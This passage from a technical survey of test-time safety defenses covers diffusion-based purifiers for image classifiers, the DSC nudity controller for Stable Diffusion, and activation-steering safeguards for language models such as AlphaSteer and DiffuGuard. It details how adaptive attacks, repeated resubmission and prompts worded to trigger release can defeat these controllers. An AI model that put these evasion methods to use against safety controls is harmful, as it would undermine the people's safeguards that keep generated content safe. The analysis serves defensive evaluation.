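Closed-loop control is the most similar of the nine to a steering controller. Its developers assumed that an altered picture's activations drift further from normal at each layer of the network. They used ordinary pictures to learn a simplified description of which activations normally occur together. For each new picture, the system measures how far each layer's activations deviate from that description. It then searches for offsets (the control signal u) that reduce the deviation, and reruns the classifier with the offsets added.

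The developers tested it only with attacks made for the classifier alone. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer u toward zero and because the gradient of the inner search was too hard to compute.

An invented example with two activations, a and b, shows the flaw in the first reason. The classifier outputs "truck" when a − 2b is positive. Ordinary pictures always have b = 0, so the controller adds u = −b to the second activation. One truck picture has a = 0.5, and the attacker can shift the two activations by 0.8 in total.

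| Picture | a | b | a − 2b without control | u | a − 2b with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attack on the classifier alone | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive attack | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The attack on the classifier alone puts the whole change into b, which counts double, and the controller removes all of it. The adaptive attack puts most of the change into a, which the control signal does not affect. The controller still works as designed, but the classifier gives the wrong answer.

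An attack can therefore succeed even when the controller intervenes, as long as the correction is insufficient. The developers' argument would be sound for a gate that blocks requests, because a request gets through only if the gate doesn't fire, but it is unsound for a controller that applies a correction and lets the process continue. Even if the log records a steering controller intervening in every attack, the controller may not have stopped any of them.

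The second reason fails because the final run only adds the offsets to the activations. Croce and colleagues treated the offsets as fixed and used the gradient of that run alone, which is a form of BPDA. This lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same number of attack steps, and a stronger search lowered it to 5.6%.

An attacker may even want the controller active. *ATAC* (2025) describes a defense that corrects pictures for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but only when a measure of instability passes a threshold. Its developers designed two attacks with full knowledge of the threshold and the size of the correction. One deliberately triggers the correction while searching for a change that misleads the whole system.

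### Purifiers that added little or nothing

AID-purifier adds a discriminator, a network that reads the classifier's activations and estimates the probability that someone has altered the picture. The system adjusts the picture in ten small steps to lower that probability, then the classifier labels the result. Croce and colleagues first attacked the classifier alone and tried the same pictures on the defended system, which labeled 56.0% correctly, compared with 49.3% for the classifier alone. When they attacked the whole system, its accuracy was 43.8%. Running only the first test would therefore have suggested a gain of 6.7 points instead of a loss of 5.5. The same reversal occurred on a version of the dataset with 100 categories, where the classifier alone scored 23.3% and the defended system scored 32.3% in the first test and 18.2% in the second.

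The purifier's design suggests that it did harm by changing the picture a second time, after the attacker. The classifier can then receive pictures further from the original than its adversarial training prepared it for. The attacker also influences the second change, because the purifier computes it from the attacker's picture.

AID-purifier did raise accuracy under attack on photographs of house numbers, from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% against a longer attack. But the classifier it defended was unusually weak, and ordinary adversarial training would have given more than 40%.

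The design of the anti-adversary defense prevents it from helping at all. It takes the classifier's first answer and changes the picture in two steps to make the classifier more confident of that answer, even if it is wrong. Apart from rare rounding errors, the final answer is always the same as the first. The defense scored 79.2% in its developers' tests because high confidence everywhere leaves a gradient attack with almost no slope to follow. An attack that uses only the predicted label doesn't depend on the slope, and it reduced accuracy to 66.6% with and without the defense.

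Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) introduced score-based purification in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*. Their system adds random noise to the picture and removes it in ten steps, using a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. It repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's answers. They tested adaptive attacks that assumed the attacker knew the exact step sizes, but their strongest attack calculated gradients as if purification returned the picture unchanged. Croce and colleagues found this approximation unnecessary because every step of the purifier has a usable gradient. Using the real gradient, averaged over 200 draws of the noise (EoT), they lowered accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7% in ten attack steps.

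### Gradients through a long sampling chain

In 2022 Nie and others extended this idea to full diffusion models with a defense called DiffPure. It adds noise to the picture for about 100 of the model's 1,000 steps and then denoises the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change without losing the subject of the picture. DiffPure works with any classifier and needs no adversarial training.

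In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) identify three obstacles to computing the gradient of a diffusion-based purification defense. First, the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and each step is a network with tens of layers. If each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it would remain. If each step enlarged it by 10%, it would grow almost 14,000-fold. Second, the usual method needs a lot of memory because it stores every step's intermediate results until the gradient has passed back through them. Third, each run includes random noise.

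DiffPure's developers saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs intermediate results by solving an equation backward. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Kang and colleagues instead stored only the picture after each step and recalculated everything else one step at a time. They also gave the attack a second objective at intermediate steps, so that it didn't depend entirely on a gradient from the end of the process. DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 46.88%. Two attacks without white-box access, which used only the system's outputs, left it at about 83%.

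Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reached almost the same figure by a different method. They calculated the gradient from a version of the chain with fewer, longer steps, and DiffPure fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. GDMP, a purifier that also uses the original picture as a guide, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. They also measured 49.28% for SODEF, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone, which supports Croce and colleagues' finding that the added component did harm.

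Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, compared five estimates of DiffPure's accuracy against changes of up to 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| DiffPure's developers | 71.29% |
| Chen and others, 2023 | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | 45.83% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA did so badly. Evaluators, including Yoon and colleagues, usually apply it by treating the purified picture as identical to the input. The two are nearly identical after blurring or JPEG compression, but a diffusion purifier makes large changes even to unaltered pictures.

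The lowest estimate used 200 attack steps with 20 draws of noise at each step. That required 4,000 purifications per picture, or about two million for the 512 test pictures. Doubling the steps or the draws changed the result by less than a percentage point, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the estimates had settled at about 46%.

### One purification or ten

The earlier results apply only to a test that purifies each final picture once. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so a picture that fails once may succeed when resubmitted. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that a single trial therefore underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same input.

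*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) counted a picture as lost if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. Under this rule, 36.91% of pictures defended by DiffPure survived attacks from earlier software. After Kassis and colleagues corrected errors in how that software calculated gradients, the figure fell to 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over ten purified copies raised it to 39.45%, so part of the weakness came from relying on one random run. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a similar worst-case figure for a diffusion purifier, 14.1%, but tested only 64 pictures.

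Gradient errors can hide almost all of a defense's weakness. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Gradient software doesn't follow that guidance path by default, so the original tests had no meaningful gradient. Accuracy was 92.67% in those tests, but fell to 2.73% with the path restored and 128 purifications per picture.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that the attack's main target is the purifier, the component added for protection. Its denoiser is a neural network that takes the attacker's picture as input, so an attack with accurate gradients can make it produce misleading pictures. In their view, researchers had misunderstood what the attack does, and developers had regarded the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker must evade.

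Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much of the protection comes from the random noise. Their version of DiffPure scored 71.9% against a standard attack when the noise could vary, but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. Purification also moved the attacked pictures further from the originals, on average more than tripling the distance from 1.08 to 3.64. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise concludes that these defenses rely on randomness to avoid effective attacks and do little to remove the attacker's changes.

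The 23.7% is too pessimistic as a forecast for a single submission, because a real attacker normally can't know the noise in advance. It is better read as the protection purification gives without help from chance. The remaining 48 points depend on keeping the noise secret and limiting how often an attacker can try. An operator can limit attempts at a login page, but Kassis and colleagues note that a spam filter usually lets the sender try again.

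### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

The newest purifiers have much better scores, but so far these come only from their own developers. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) optimizes the picture toward a blend of denoised versions made at different noise levels. Heavily noised versions keep the overall structure but lose the attacker's fine changes, while lightly noised ones keep more detail. The simplest form, TARO-2, scored 88.27% against an attack that used a one-step approximation of the gradient. It scored 71.09% on 128 pictures against a different attack that followed the full chain.

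A version that adds a learned model of attackers' changes was more robust, scoring 87.50% in the full-chain test. It scored 90.10% on 64 pictures against an attack from Kassis and colleagues that reduced a variant of DiffPure to zero. If independent tests confirm these results, the defense would be well ahead of the best adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison, which scored 66%. Wesego and Rooshenas are unusually careful about gradients, and they removed one suspicious part of their design to confirm that the robustness didn't depend on it. But the samples are small, and DiffPure's original 71% also came from an adaptive test by its developers.

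Testing has improved unevenly. *NADD* (2026), a purifier from January, follows Lee and Kim's procedure, with a shortened chain for the gradient and 20 draws of noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), from June, adds a gate that decides when a defense for CLIP should intervene. Its developers assumed that attackers don't know the defense exists, so they tested it only with images made to fool undefended CLIP, the kind of test that gave AID-purifier its apparent gain.

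Some purifiers now contain a complete controller. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes one that computes a score for each picture and uses it to set how much noise to add. The score is a risk estimator, and the rule that converts it into a noise level is a scheduler. Because the noise level depends on the picture, unlike in a fixed purifier, an attacker can look for a change that both misleads the classifier and results in a noise level too low to remove it.

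### What carries over to generated text and images

The percentages don't carry over to language models, because they were measured under a limit of 8/255 that has no equivalent in a chat window, where an attacker can rewrite the whole request. Kassis and colleagues showed how much the percentages depend on this limit by replacing it with a measure of visible similarity. They made smooth changes across many neighboring pixels that a person would still not notice, and DiffPure with majority voting fell to 3.13% or less. Adversarial training, the most durable defense under the old limit, didn't help, and an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure scored 0.78%.

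In another respect, generators are harder to attack than these classifiers. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack on a classifier, but an attack on a generator also has to produce a usable answer. The classifier results therefore don't predict how often attacks on a generator will succeed.

The problems with gradients apply almost directly to image generators. Language models differ because their input is discrete text, so an attacker can't change a word by a small fraction. With either kind of model, a user can usually resubmit a prompt and get a different result, so an attack success rate based on one output per prompt has the same flaw as a test that purifies each picture once.

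A defense that multiplies computation by 518 would hardly be practical for a chat service, and controllers such as CSTI exist partly to save computation. Such a defense also takes a lot of computation to evaluate, because every attack step has to run it. Croce and colleagues suggest that this could become an advantage if the defender's extra computation forced even more on the attacker, but none of the nine defenses demonstrated this.

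The finding that an added component can weaken a system applies only to some designs. A gate that can block requests but changes nothing else can't let through anything the system would have stopped without it. A controller that alters activations or a partly denoised image could, because it changes what the generator and any later checks receive. A controller that decides which other checks run could too, which is how Jev's tiers released an answer to a prompt that the single gate would have blocked.

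## A safety controller for image generation, step by step

Decoupled Safety Control (DSC), published in October 2026, alters a partly denoised picture during generation, so it could weaken a system as well as protect it. It works alongside another safeguard, and its developers, at Chinese universities and Tencent among others, attached it to two older ones for the open image model Stable Diffusion, SLD and SAFREE. Adding it to SAFREE reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 prompts designed to produce nudity from 60.1% to 16.7%. All the prompts came from published collections, and the developers report no attack optimized against DSC itself.

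### The two safeguards underneath

The simplest way to steer a picture away from something is negative prompting, which *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) writes as

guided prediction = e(prompt) − λ × [e(unsafe) − e(none)]

Here e(...) is the noise that the network predicts when it receives the user's prompt, a description of the unsafe content, or no text. The weight λ is the same at every step and for every request, so this method does not estimate risk.

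Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, made the push depend on the prompt and the picture so far. SLD describes unsafe content with a list of 20 terms, such as "violence" and "nudity". It adds a safety term to classifier-free guidance, whose scale is g:

guided prediction = e(none) + g × [e(prompt) − e(none) − safety term]

safety term = μ × [e(unsafe) − e(none)]

SLD sets μ separately for each number in the latent. If e(prompt) − e(unsafe) is below a threshold, μ grows with the size of that difference, up to a cap of 1. Otherwise μ is zero and SLD leaves that number alone. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this as guidance that is active only where the prompt and the unsafe description pull in the same direction. SLD also carries part of each correction into later steps, so repeated corrections in the same direction build up.

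Schramowski and colleagues tested four SLD settings on 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators and that were likely to give inappropriate results. Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time without SLD and 9% with the strongest setting. The classifiers that judged the pictures wrongly flag about 9% of acceptable ones, so the true figure may be lower. Schramowski and colleagues still recommend a separate check on the finished picture for sensitive uses, such as products for children.

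*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) works mainly on the prompt. It starts from the embeddings of unsafe keywords, the vectors that represent those words inside the model, which together span an "unsafe subspace". It removes each token of the user's prompt in turn and measures how far the rest of the prompt lies from that subspace. If removing a token leaves a distance more than 1% above the average for the other tokens, SAFREE treats the token as unsafe and removes the unsafe directions from its embedding. A later stage adjusts coarse features of the developing picture.

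SAFREE also decides how many denoising steps should use the filtered prompt:

number of steps = 10 × sigmoid(1 − similarity), rounded

The similarity is the cosine between the original and projected embeddings, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A similarity of 1 gives 5 steps and a similarity of 0 gives 7. The user's wording therefore directly sets part of the schedule, though only within a narrow range. Yoon and colleagues found that this stage improves image quality but can slightly weaken the filtering.

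### Early or late?

Three of SLD's four settings start intervening only after 7 to 15 steps, because Schramowski and colleagues wanted to keep the picture's overall composition. Kim, Kim and Park's method, SGF (*Safety-Guided Flow*, 2026), instead pushes the picture away from 515 stored unsafe images during the first 22% of the process and then stops. In their tests, the ASR was lowest when guidance came in the earliest steps. It rose when they moved the guidance window later or spread the same total guidance over a longer window. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) also gives the early steps the most weight.

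Stopping early also improves image quality. Kim and colleagues tested SGF on a model that had memorized its training pictures, and used SGF to steer the model away from those pictures. They measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better. FID was 43.07 with guidance throughout and 32.44 when guidance stopped early. The two schedules reduced copying by nearly the same amount.

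Kim and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for stopping at the cutoff, which assumes that an image on course to be safe at that point will remain so without further intervention. This is plausible for ordinary prompts, since the late steps mostly add detail. But an attacker would look for exceptions, and a test on published prompts can't rule them out.

Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control*, call current ways of scheduling guidance "largely heuristic". They treat guidance strength as a control policy that can depend on the time, the current sample and the condition. Such a policy can fail if it reacts too strongly to its own estimates. One earlier adaptive scheme bases its weight on the estimated odds that the picture contains the unwanted concept, and *Concept Removal Guidance* points out that this weight becomes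 extremely sensitive to the estimated probability as that probability approaches 1. Raising the estimate from 0.98 to 0.99 takes the odds from 49 to 99, so an error of 0.01 can roughly double the weight.

### One denoising step under DSC

*Decoupled Safety Control* argues that SLD and SAFREE use the same description of unsafe content for too many purposes. The description specifies what to avoid, signals whether it is present, shapes the correction and determines how long the correction lasts. The paper argues that this works poorly when harmful and harmless content are mixed, because the safeguard then either does too little or damages parts of the picture it should keep.

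DSC divides the work into five stages. At every step the baseline safeguard first computes its usual result. DSC then extracts evidence, which consists of two differences between noise predictions:

| Evidence | With SLD | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, d⁻ | e(prompt) − e(unsafe) | e(prompt) − e(filtered) |
| Benign, d⁺ | e(prompt) − e(none) | e(filtered) − e(none) |

With SAFREE, d⁻ is the change the filter makes to the prediction, and d⁺ is the prompt's remaining influence. The baseline safeguard has already computed all the predictions needed for both, which helps explain why DSC adds only 0.158 seconds to the 4.938 seconds SAFREE takes per image.

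DSC can respond through one of three routes. The suppressive route applies a correction directly. The balanced route applies the correction after removing some of the part that would affect harmless content. The release route adds no correction and leaves the baseline safeguard's result unchanged.

The second stage describes each of two routes, the suppressive and the balanced, with four numbers. Let g be the direction in which a route would push the picture, and h the direction that preserves the rest of the prompt. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

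unsafe pressure: π = ½ × [1 + cos(g, d⁻)]

preservation demand: κ = ½ × [1 + cos(h, d⁺)]

entanglement: η = max[0, cos(g, h)]

support: ω = average of the support map

Pressure is high if the route's push agrees with the unsafe evidence. Preservation demand is high if the direction DSC is meant to preserve agrees with the benign evidence. Despite its name, it measures how compatible the route is with harmless content. Entanglement is high if the push overlaps with content that DSC should keep. The support map gives each part of the picture or prompt a value between 0 and 1 for how much the route applies there. If a route has no map, its support is 1.

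The third stage selects a route. A route is admissible only if κ and ω are high enough and η is low enough:

κ ≥ τκ, η ≤ τη, ω ≥ τω

DSC picks the admissible route with the highest unsafe pressure. If neither route is admissible, it picks release.

In this example step, the values and thresholds are invented. κ must be at least 0.70, η at most 0.40, and ω at least 0.10.

| Route | π | κ | η | ω | Admissible? |
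|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressive | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 | No, η is too high |
| Balanced | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes |

The suppressive route has the higher pressure, but its correction would disturb too much harmless content. DSC chooses the balanced route.

The fourth stage builds the correction. The balanced route subtracts a fraction η/τη of the part of the raw correction that lies along h. In the example, this fraction is 0.20/0.40, or one half. If the raw correction has length 1 and the support is even, the part along h has length 0.20. DSC removes 0.10 of it, leaving a correction of length about 0.98.

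The last stage sets the strength and the timing:

executed correction = (1 − ρ) × α × correction

The strength α scales the correction toward the length of the baseline safeguard's correction, but with SAFREE, α stays between 0.94 and 1.22. For example, if the baseline's correction has length 1.10, α is about 1.12, and early in the process, when ρ is zero, DSC adds a correction of length 1.10 to the baseline's result. The narrow range for α prevents the kind of runaway weight that *Concept Removal Guidance* describes.

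Now suppose a different wording raises the balanced route's entanglement from 0.20 to 0.45 and changes nothing else in the table. Then neither route is admissible, so DSC adds no correction, although the unsafe pressure is as high as before.

### Timed release

The quantity ρ is the degree of release. If DSC has chosen the release route, ρ is 1. Otherwise it stays at zero until 72% of the steps are complete and then rises in a straight line, with a ceiling of 0.85. For the 50 steps used in most of the experiments, release begins at step 36:

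ρ = (step − 36) / 14, up to 0.85

| Step | ρ | Share of the correction applied |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 36 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 43 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 47 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 48 to 50 | 0.85 | 15% |

DSC therefore stays at full strength more than three times as long as SGF is on. The two methods apply different corrections, so their best schedules may well differ. The developers set DSC's schedule and thresholds on separate calibration data and kept them fixed for every test.

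### How well it worked

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three collections of prompts: Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts), UnlearnDiff (116) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000). The table shows the ASR on each, according to the nudity detector NudeNet:

| System | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% |
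| SLD + DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

DSC improved on both baseline safeguards by a wide margin, but its advantage over SGF is less certain in some cases. With SAFREE, the difference on Ring-A-Bell (5.1% versus 2.5%) is two pictures, and the difference on UnlearnDiff is about three. The evidence from MMA-Diffusion is much stronger. The 95% confidence interval for SAFREE with DSC on that benchmark is 14.5% to 19.0%, and the reduction compared with SGF is between 22.4 and 28.8 percentage points.

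Comparisons across papers are riskier. Yoon and colleagues reported an ASR of 11.4% for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, less than half the figure above. The DSC comparison follows Kim and colleagues' protocol, and its figures for the older methods match theirs exactly.

The developers also checked whether DSC had only learned to avoid detection by NudeNet. Five doctoral students rated the MMA-Diffusion pictures without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 13.1% of the pictures from SAFREE with DSC unsafe, compared with 47.9% with SGF. Three other automatic judges rated between 6.9% and 17.4% of the pictures unsafe with DSC, and between 43.7% and 51.4% with SGF. This is good evidence that the pictures were safer. However, the raters didn't judge SAFREE alone on these prompts, so the evidence for the full drop from 60.1% to 16.7% comes only from NudeNet.

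On CoPro, a collection that covers seven kinds of unsafe content, adding DSC to SAFREE reduced the average share of inappropriate pictures from 15.3% to 8.8%, as measured by an automatic classifier. Human raters found a smaller improvement with SAFREE, from 13.0% to 10.7%, but a larger one with SLD, from 18.3% to 11.9%, compared with 17.0% to 13.1% by the classifier. DSC also worked on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where it reduced the ASR for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%.

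SAFREE did little damage to harmless pictures on average. FID improved from 25.29 to 20.95, while a score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 30.98 to 30.36. These averages can hide damage to particular kinds of harmless picture, such as medical illustrations or classical nudes.

### Five stages that depend on one another

To find out which stages matter, the developers replaced each one in turn with SAFREE's default behavior and repeated the MMA-Diffusion test:

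| Stage replaced | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Evidence extraction | 39.4% |
| Control states | 41.9% |
| Route selection | 45.2% |
| Correction | 46.2% |
| Strength and timed release | 49.2% |
| All (SAFREE alone) | 60.1% |

Replacing any single stage eliminated more than half of DSC's 43.4-point gain, and replacing the last stage eliminated three quarters. The individual losses add up to far more than the total gain, so the gain can't be divided into separate contributions from each stage. Because the stages depend on one another, an attack that disrupted just one might remove much of the protection. The experiment doesn't show that such an attack exists, because the developers made the replacements themselves.

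They also recorded what DSC did while it ran. Its own routes accounted for most decisions on MMA-Diffusion, and it seldom fell back on SAFREE's default. Corrections were larger when unsafe pressure was high, averaging 2.01 in the top quarter of cases and 1.13 in the bottom quarter, and smaller when preservation demand was high. DSC therefore worked as designed on these prompts, but this doesn't tell us how it would behave on prompts chosen to disturb it.

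### The prompts were not aimed at DSC

Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion are adversarial in that researchers searched for prompts that make an image model produce nudity. According to Kim and colleagues, the target was plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attacks are static for DSC because none of the prompts reflects knowledge of its routes, thresholds or release schedule.

The developers computed the confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the prompts in the collection. The intervals therefore show how much the result might vary with a different sample of similar prompts, not how DSC would do against an adaptive attack.

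### What a successful attack would put at stake

Like other estimates made from a generator's internal state, the control states depend on the user's prompt, and the thresholds they must meet are fixed. The user therefore has some influence over whether DSC intervenes.

The rule for choosing a route makes this influence more important. Unsafe pressure only ranks routes that have already passed the three admissibility tests, so DSC can measure strong evidence of unsafe content and still add no correction, as in the second version of the worked example. The developers chose to keep the baseline's result rather than risk damaging the picture with a correction they can't trust. That is probably the right choice for honest users, but it also makes DSC's contribution depend on conditions an attacker may be able to change.

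If an attack caused release at every step and still produced the forbidden picture as often as before, the ASR would return to the baseline's. On MMA-Diffusion, it would rise from 16.7% to 60.1% with SAFREE and from 16.9% to 88.1% with SLD. If the attack caused full release on a random half of the prompts, the ASR with SAFREE would be about 38%. An attack on the controller could therefore undo at least DSC's measured gain.

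More protection could be lost, because the baseline's 60.1% was also measured on static prompts. The same wording might get past SAFREE's filter too. DSC's unsafe evidence is the difference this filter makes, so if the filter misses something, DSC has less evidence to use, and the two safeguards may fail together. A badly chosen correction could also do more harm than no correction, as happened with some of the test-time defenses for classifiers.

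An attack may, however, be hard to find. A wording that causes release might also spoil the picture the attacker wants, and a late release might not matter because the layout is already settled. Nobody has measured how often these difficulties would stop an attacker. Measuring this requires optimizing attacks against the baseline alone and against the baseline with DSC, and recording the route and the four states at every step along with the final picture. The timed release needs a separate test that compares the picture the model predicts at step 36 with the finished one. A failed gradient search would be weak evidence that no attack exists, because route selection is another on-off decision.

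### DSC as one layer

DSC's developers describe it modestly as "a practical layer of safety control". They acknowledge that released prompt sets don't capture every deployment, and warn that people may probe or circumvent safety mechanisms in practice.

DSC is a useful addition to SAFREE. It adds about 3% to the running time and requires no retraining. Many people who misuse an image generator will type a plain request or copy a prompt they found online, and the static results are a reasonable guide to how DSC handles such prompts. An operator who adds DSC to SAFREE can expect fewer unsafe pictures from these users. But neither DSC nor the safeguards beneath it can refuse a request, so the operator still needs something that can withhold a finished picture, as Schramowski and colleagues advised for SLD.

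The developers published DSC's formulas and fixed parameters but no code, and they describe only in words how it forms each route's candidate correction. Anyone who wants to test DSC independently by attacking it would first have to rebuild it and check that the copy also scores about 16.7% on the static prompts.

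## Controllers that steer language models

Some safeguards for language models also correct an answer while the model is producing it, much as DSC corrects a picture. Most of them use activation steering, which changes the model's activations as it runs. Unlike DSC's developers, several teams have reported attacks on their own steering defenses. In these tests, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from under 2% to over 50%, and the attacks called "adaptive" varied widely.

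### One vector for every request

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations, h. The simplest form of steering adds the same vector to h for every request:

h′ = h + λ × r

r = average activation when the model refuses − average activation when it complies

The vector r points from compliance toward refusal, and λ sets how strongly it is applied. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with jailbreaks from seven existing methods. The fixed vector raised the share of jailbreaks the model resisted from 48% to 100%, but it also cut the model's answer rate on 250 safe questions that sound dangerous from 92.4% to 4.0%.

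Steering therefore has to depend on the request. One option is to steer only when a risk score crosses a threshold. CAST, a method of this kind, misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests in the same tests, and the model solved none of them.

### AlphaSteer and the null space

AlphaSteer computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λ × Δh

The developers fit the matrix Δ in two stages. They first collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and look for directions in which these activations have almost no component. AlphaSteer treats the 60% of directions with the smallest components as the null space, although strictly the null space contains only directions in which the component is exactly zero. Δ responds only to the selected directions, so Δh is close to zero for a harmless prompt. The developers then use a regression on 2,000 harmful prompts to set Δ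 so that Δh is close to r for those prompts.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, a and b, and b was always zero for harmless prompts. Δ could then multiply r by b. A harmless prompt would get no push, and a harmful one with b = 1 would get the full push. A harmful prompt worded so that b = 0.8 would get 80% of it. The size of Δh thus serves as the risk score and helps set the strength of the push.

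With AlphaSteer, Llama resisted 91.9% of the jailbreaks and still answered 91.2% of the safe questions, and its mathematics scores did not drop. However, a small reduction in λ removes most of the protection against some disguises. For three variants of one disguise, the model resisted between 84% and 100% of attacks at the default λ of 0.5, but at most 15% at 0.4. A wording that made Δh a fifth smaller would have roughly the same effect as lowering λ to 0.4.

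Closed-loop control, a similar defense for image classifiers, failed because the attacker could use the directions it left uncorrected. This may be harder with text, because the wording has to produce harmless-looking activations while still getting the model to carry out the harmful request.

### BarrierSteer and the learned boundary

Control engineers use barrier functions to keep a robot inside a safe region. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to activations. It trains small neural networks on activations from safe and unsafe answers and combines the networks into a score B, which should be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones.

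BarrierSteer does nothing while B is at or above zero. If B is negative, the controller takes the change in activation since the previous token and finds the smallest adjustment to it that satisfies

(change in B) + α × B ≥ 0

Suppose B is −2, the model's own movement would lower it by 0.5, and α is 0.1. B must rise by at least 0.2, so the controller pushes the activation in the direction that raises B fastest, far enough to add 0.7. The net rise of 0.2 is only a tenth of the deficit, so one correction usually leaves the activation on the unsafe side. A larger α recovers more of the deficit at each token but disturbs the answer more.

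The direction of the push matters as well as its timing. On Gemma 2 9B, static attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time without a defense. The rate was 18.2% when Tran and colleagues used the same networks only to decide when to add a fixed vector, and 0% when the networks also computed the push.

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction moves activations toward the region the networks learned to treat as safe. They state that this does not guarantee safe text in the worst case. The networks learn from limited data, and the model's later layers can still turn a safe-looking activation into an unsafe answer.

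### Feedback from one layer to the next

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapt the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in industrial automation. The error r(k) at layer k is the gap between the average activation for prompts that show the wanted behavior and the average for prompts that don't. The steering vector is

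u(k) = Kp × r(k) + Ki × [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + Kd × [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The proportional term responds to the current error. Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods use only this term and can leave a lasting error. The integral term adds up earlier errors, so the correction grows when a small error persists, but it can overshoot. The derivative term responds to changes in the error and dampens the overshoot. If the error is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 at three successive layers, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the vector at the third layer is 0.5 + 0.16 − 0.005 = 0.655.

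The errors are averages over training prompts, so the developer calculates the vectors once and every request gets the same ones. The vectors therefore stay the same during an attack, whatever the attacker writes. A version that measured the error separately for each request would be a safety controller, and the attacker's words would then influence the accumulated sum.

### When the order of writing is part of the defense

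Text diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, they predict a token for every blank, keep the predictions they are most confident about, and blank out the rest again. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that forced the first word of the answer to be "Sorry" at different steps. Doing this early lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 22.6 points more than doing it midway.

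DiffuGuard therefore makes the early choices less predictable:

selection score = (1 − α) × confidence + α × random number from 0 to 1

α at step n of N = α₀ × [1 − (n − 1) / (N − 1)]

Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a token that begins a harmful answer and 0.7 to one that begins a refusal, and it can keep only one. Without randomness, it always keeps the harmful token. With α₀ = 0.3 and 64 steps, it has a 14% chance of keeping the refusal token at the first step. That chance then shrinks, and is zero from step 29 onward.

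A second component estimates risk by comparing the average activation for the whole prompt with the average for the core request without the attacker's surrounding text. If the two differ too much, DiffuGuard blanks out part of the first block of the answer and rewrites it, forbidding the removed tokens in their old positions. To make this comparison, the system must identify the core request within text that the attacker wrote.

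The audit provides most of the protection against attacks designed for text diffusion models. Two such attacks succeeded 93.7% and 98.7% of the time on LLaDA, an open model. The unmasking schedule alone lowered these rates only to 90.0% and 98.1%, while the audit alone lowered them to 63.1% and 51.9%. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, only the schedule helped, reducing the attack success rate from 24.0% to 21.0%.

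Across four models and six sets of attacks, DiffuGuard reduced the average ASR from 47.9% to 27.8%. The developers' headline figure of 14.7% combines DiffuGuard with a safety reminder in the prompt, and the reminder alone reduced the average to about 33%.

### Steering without a risk estimate

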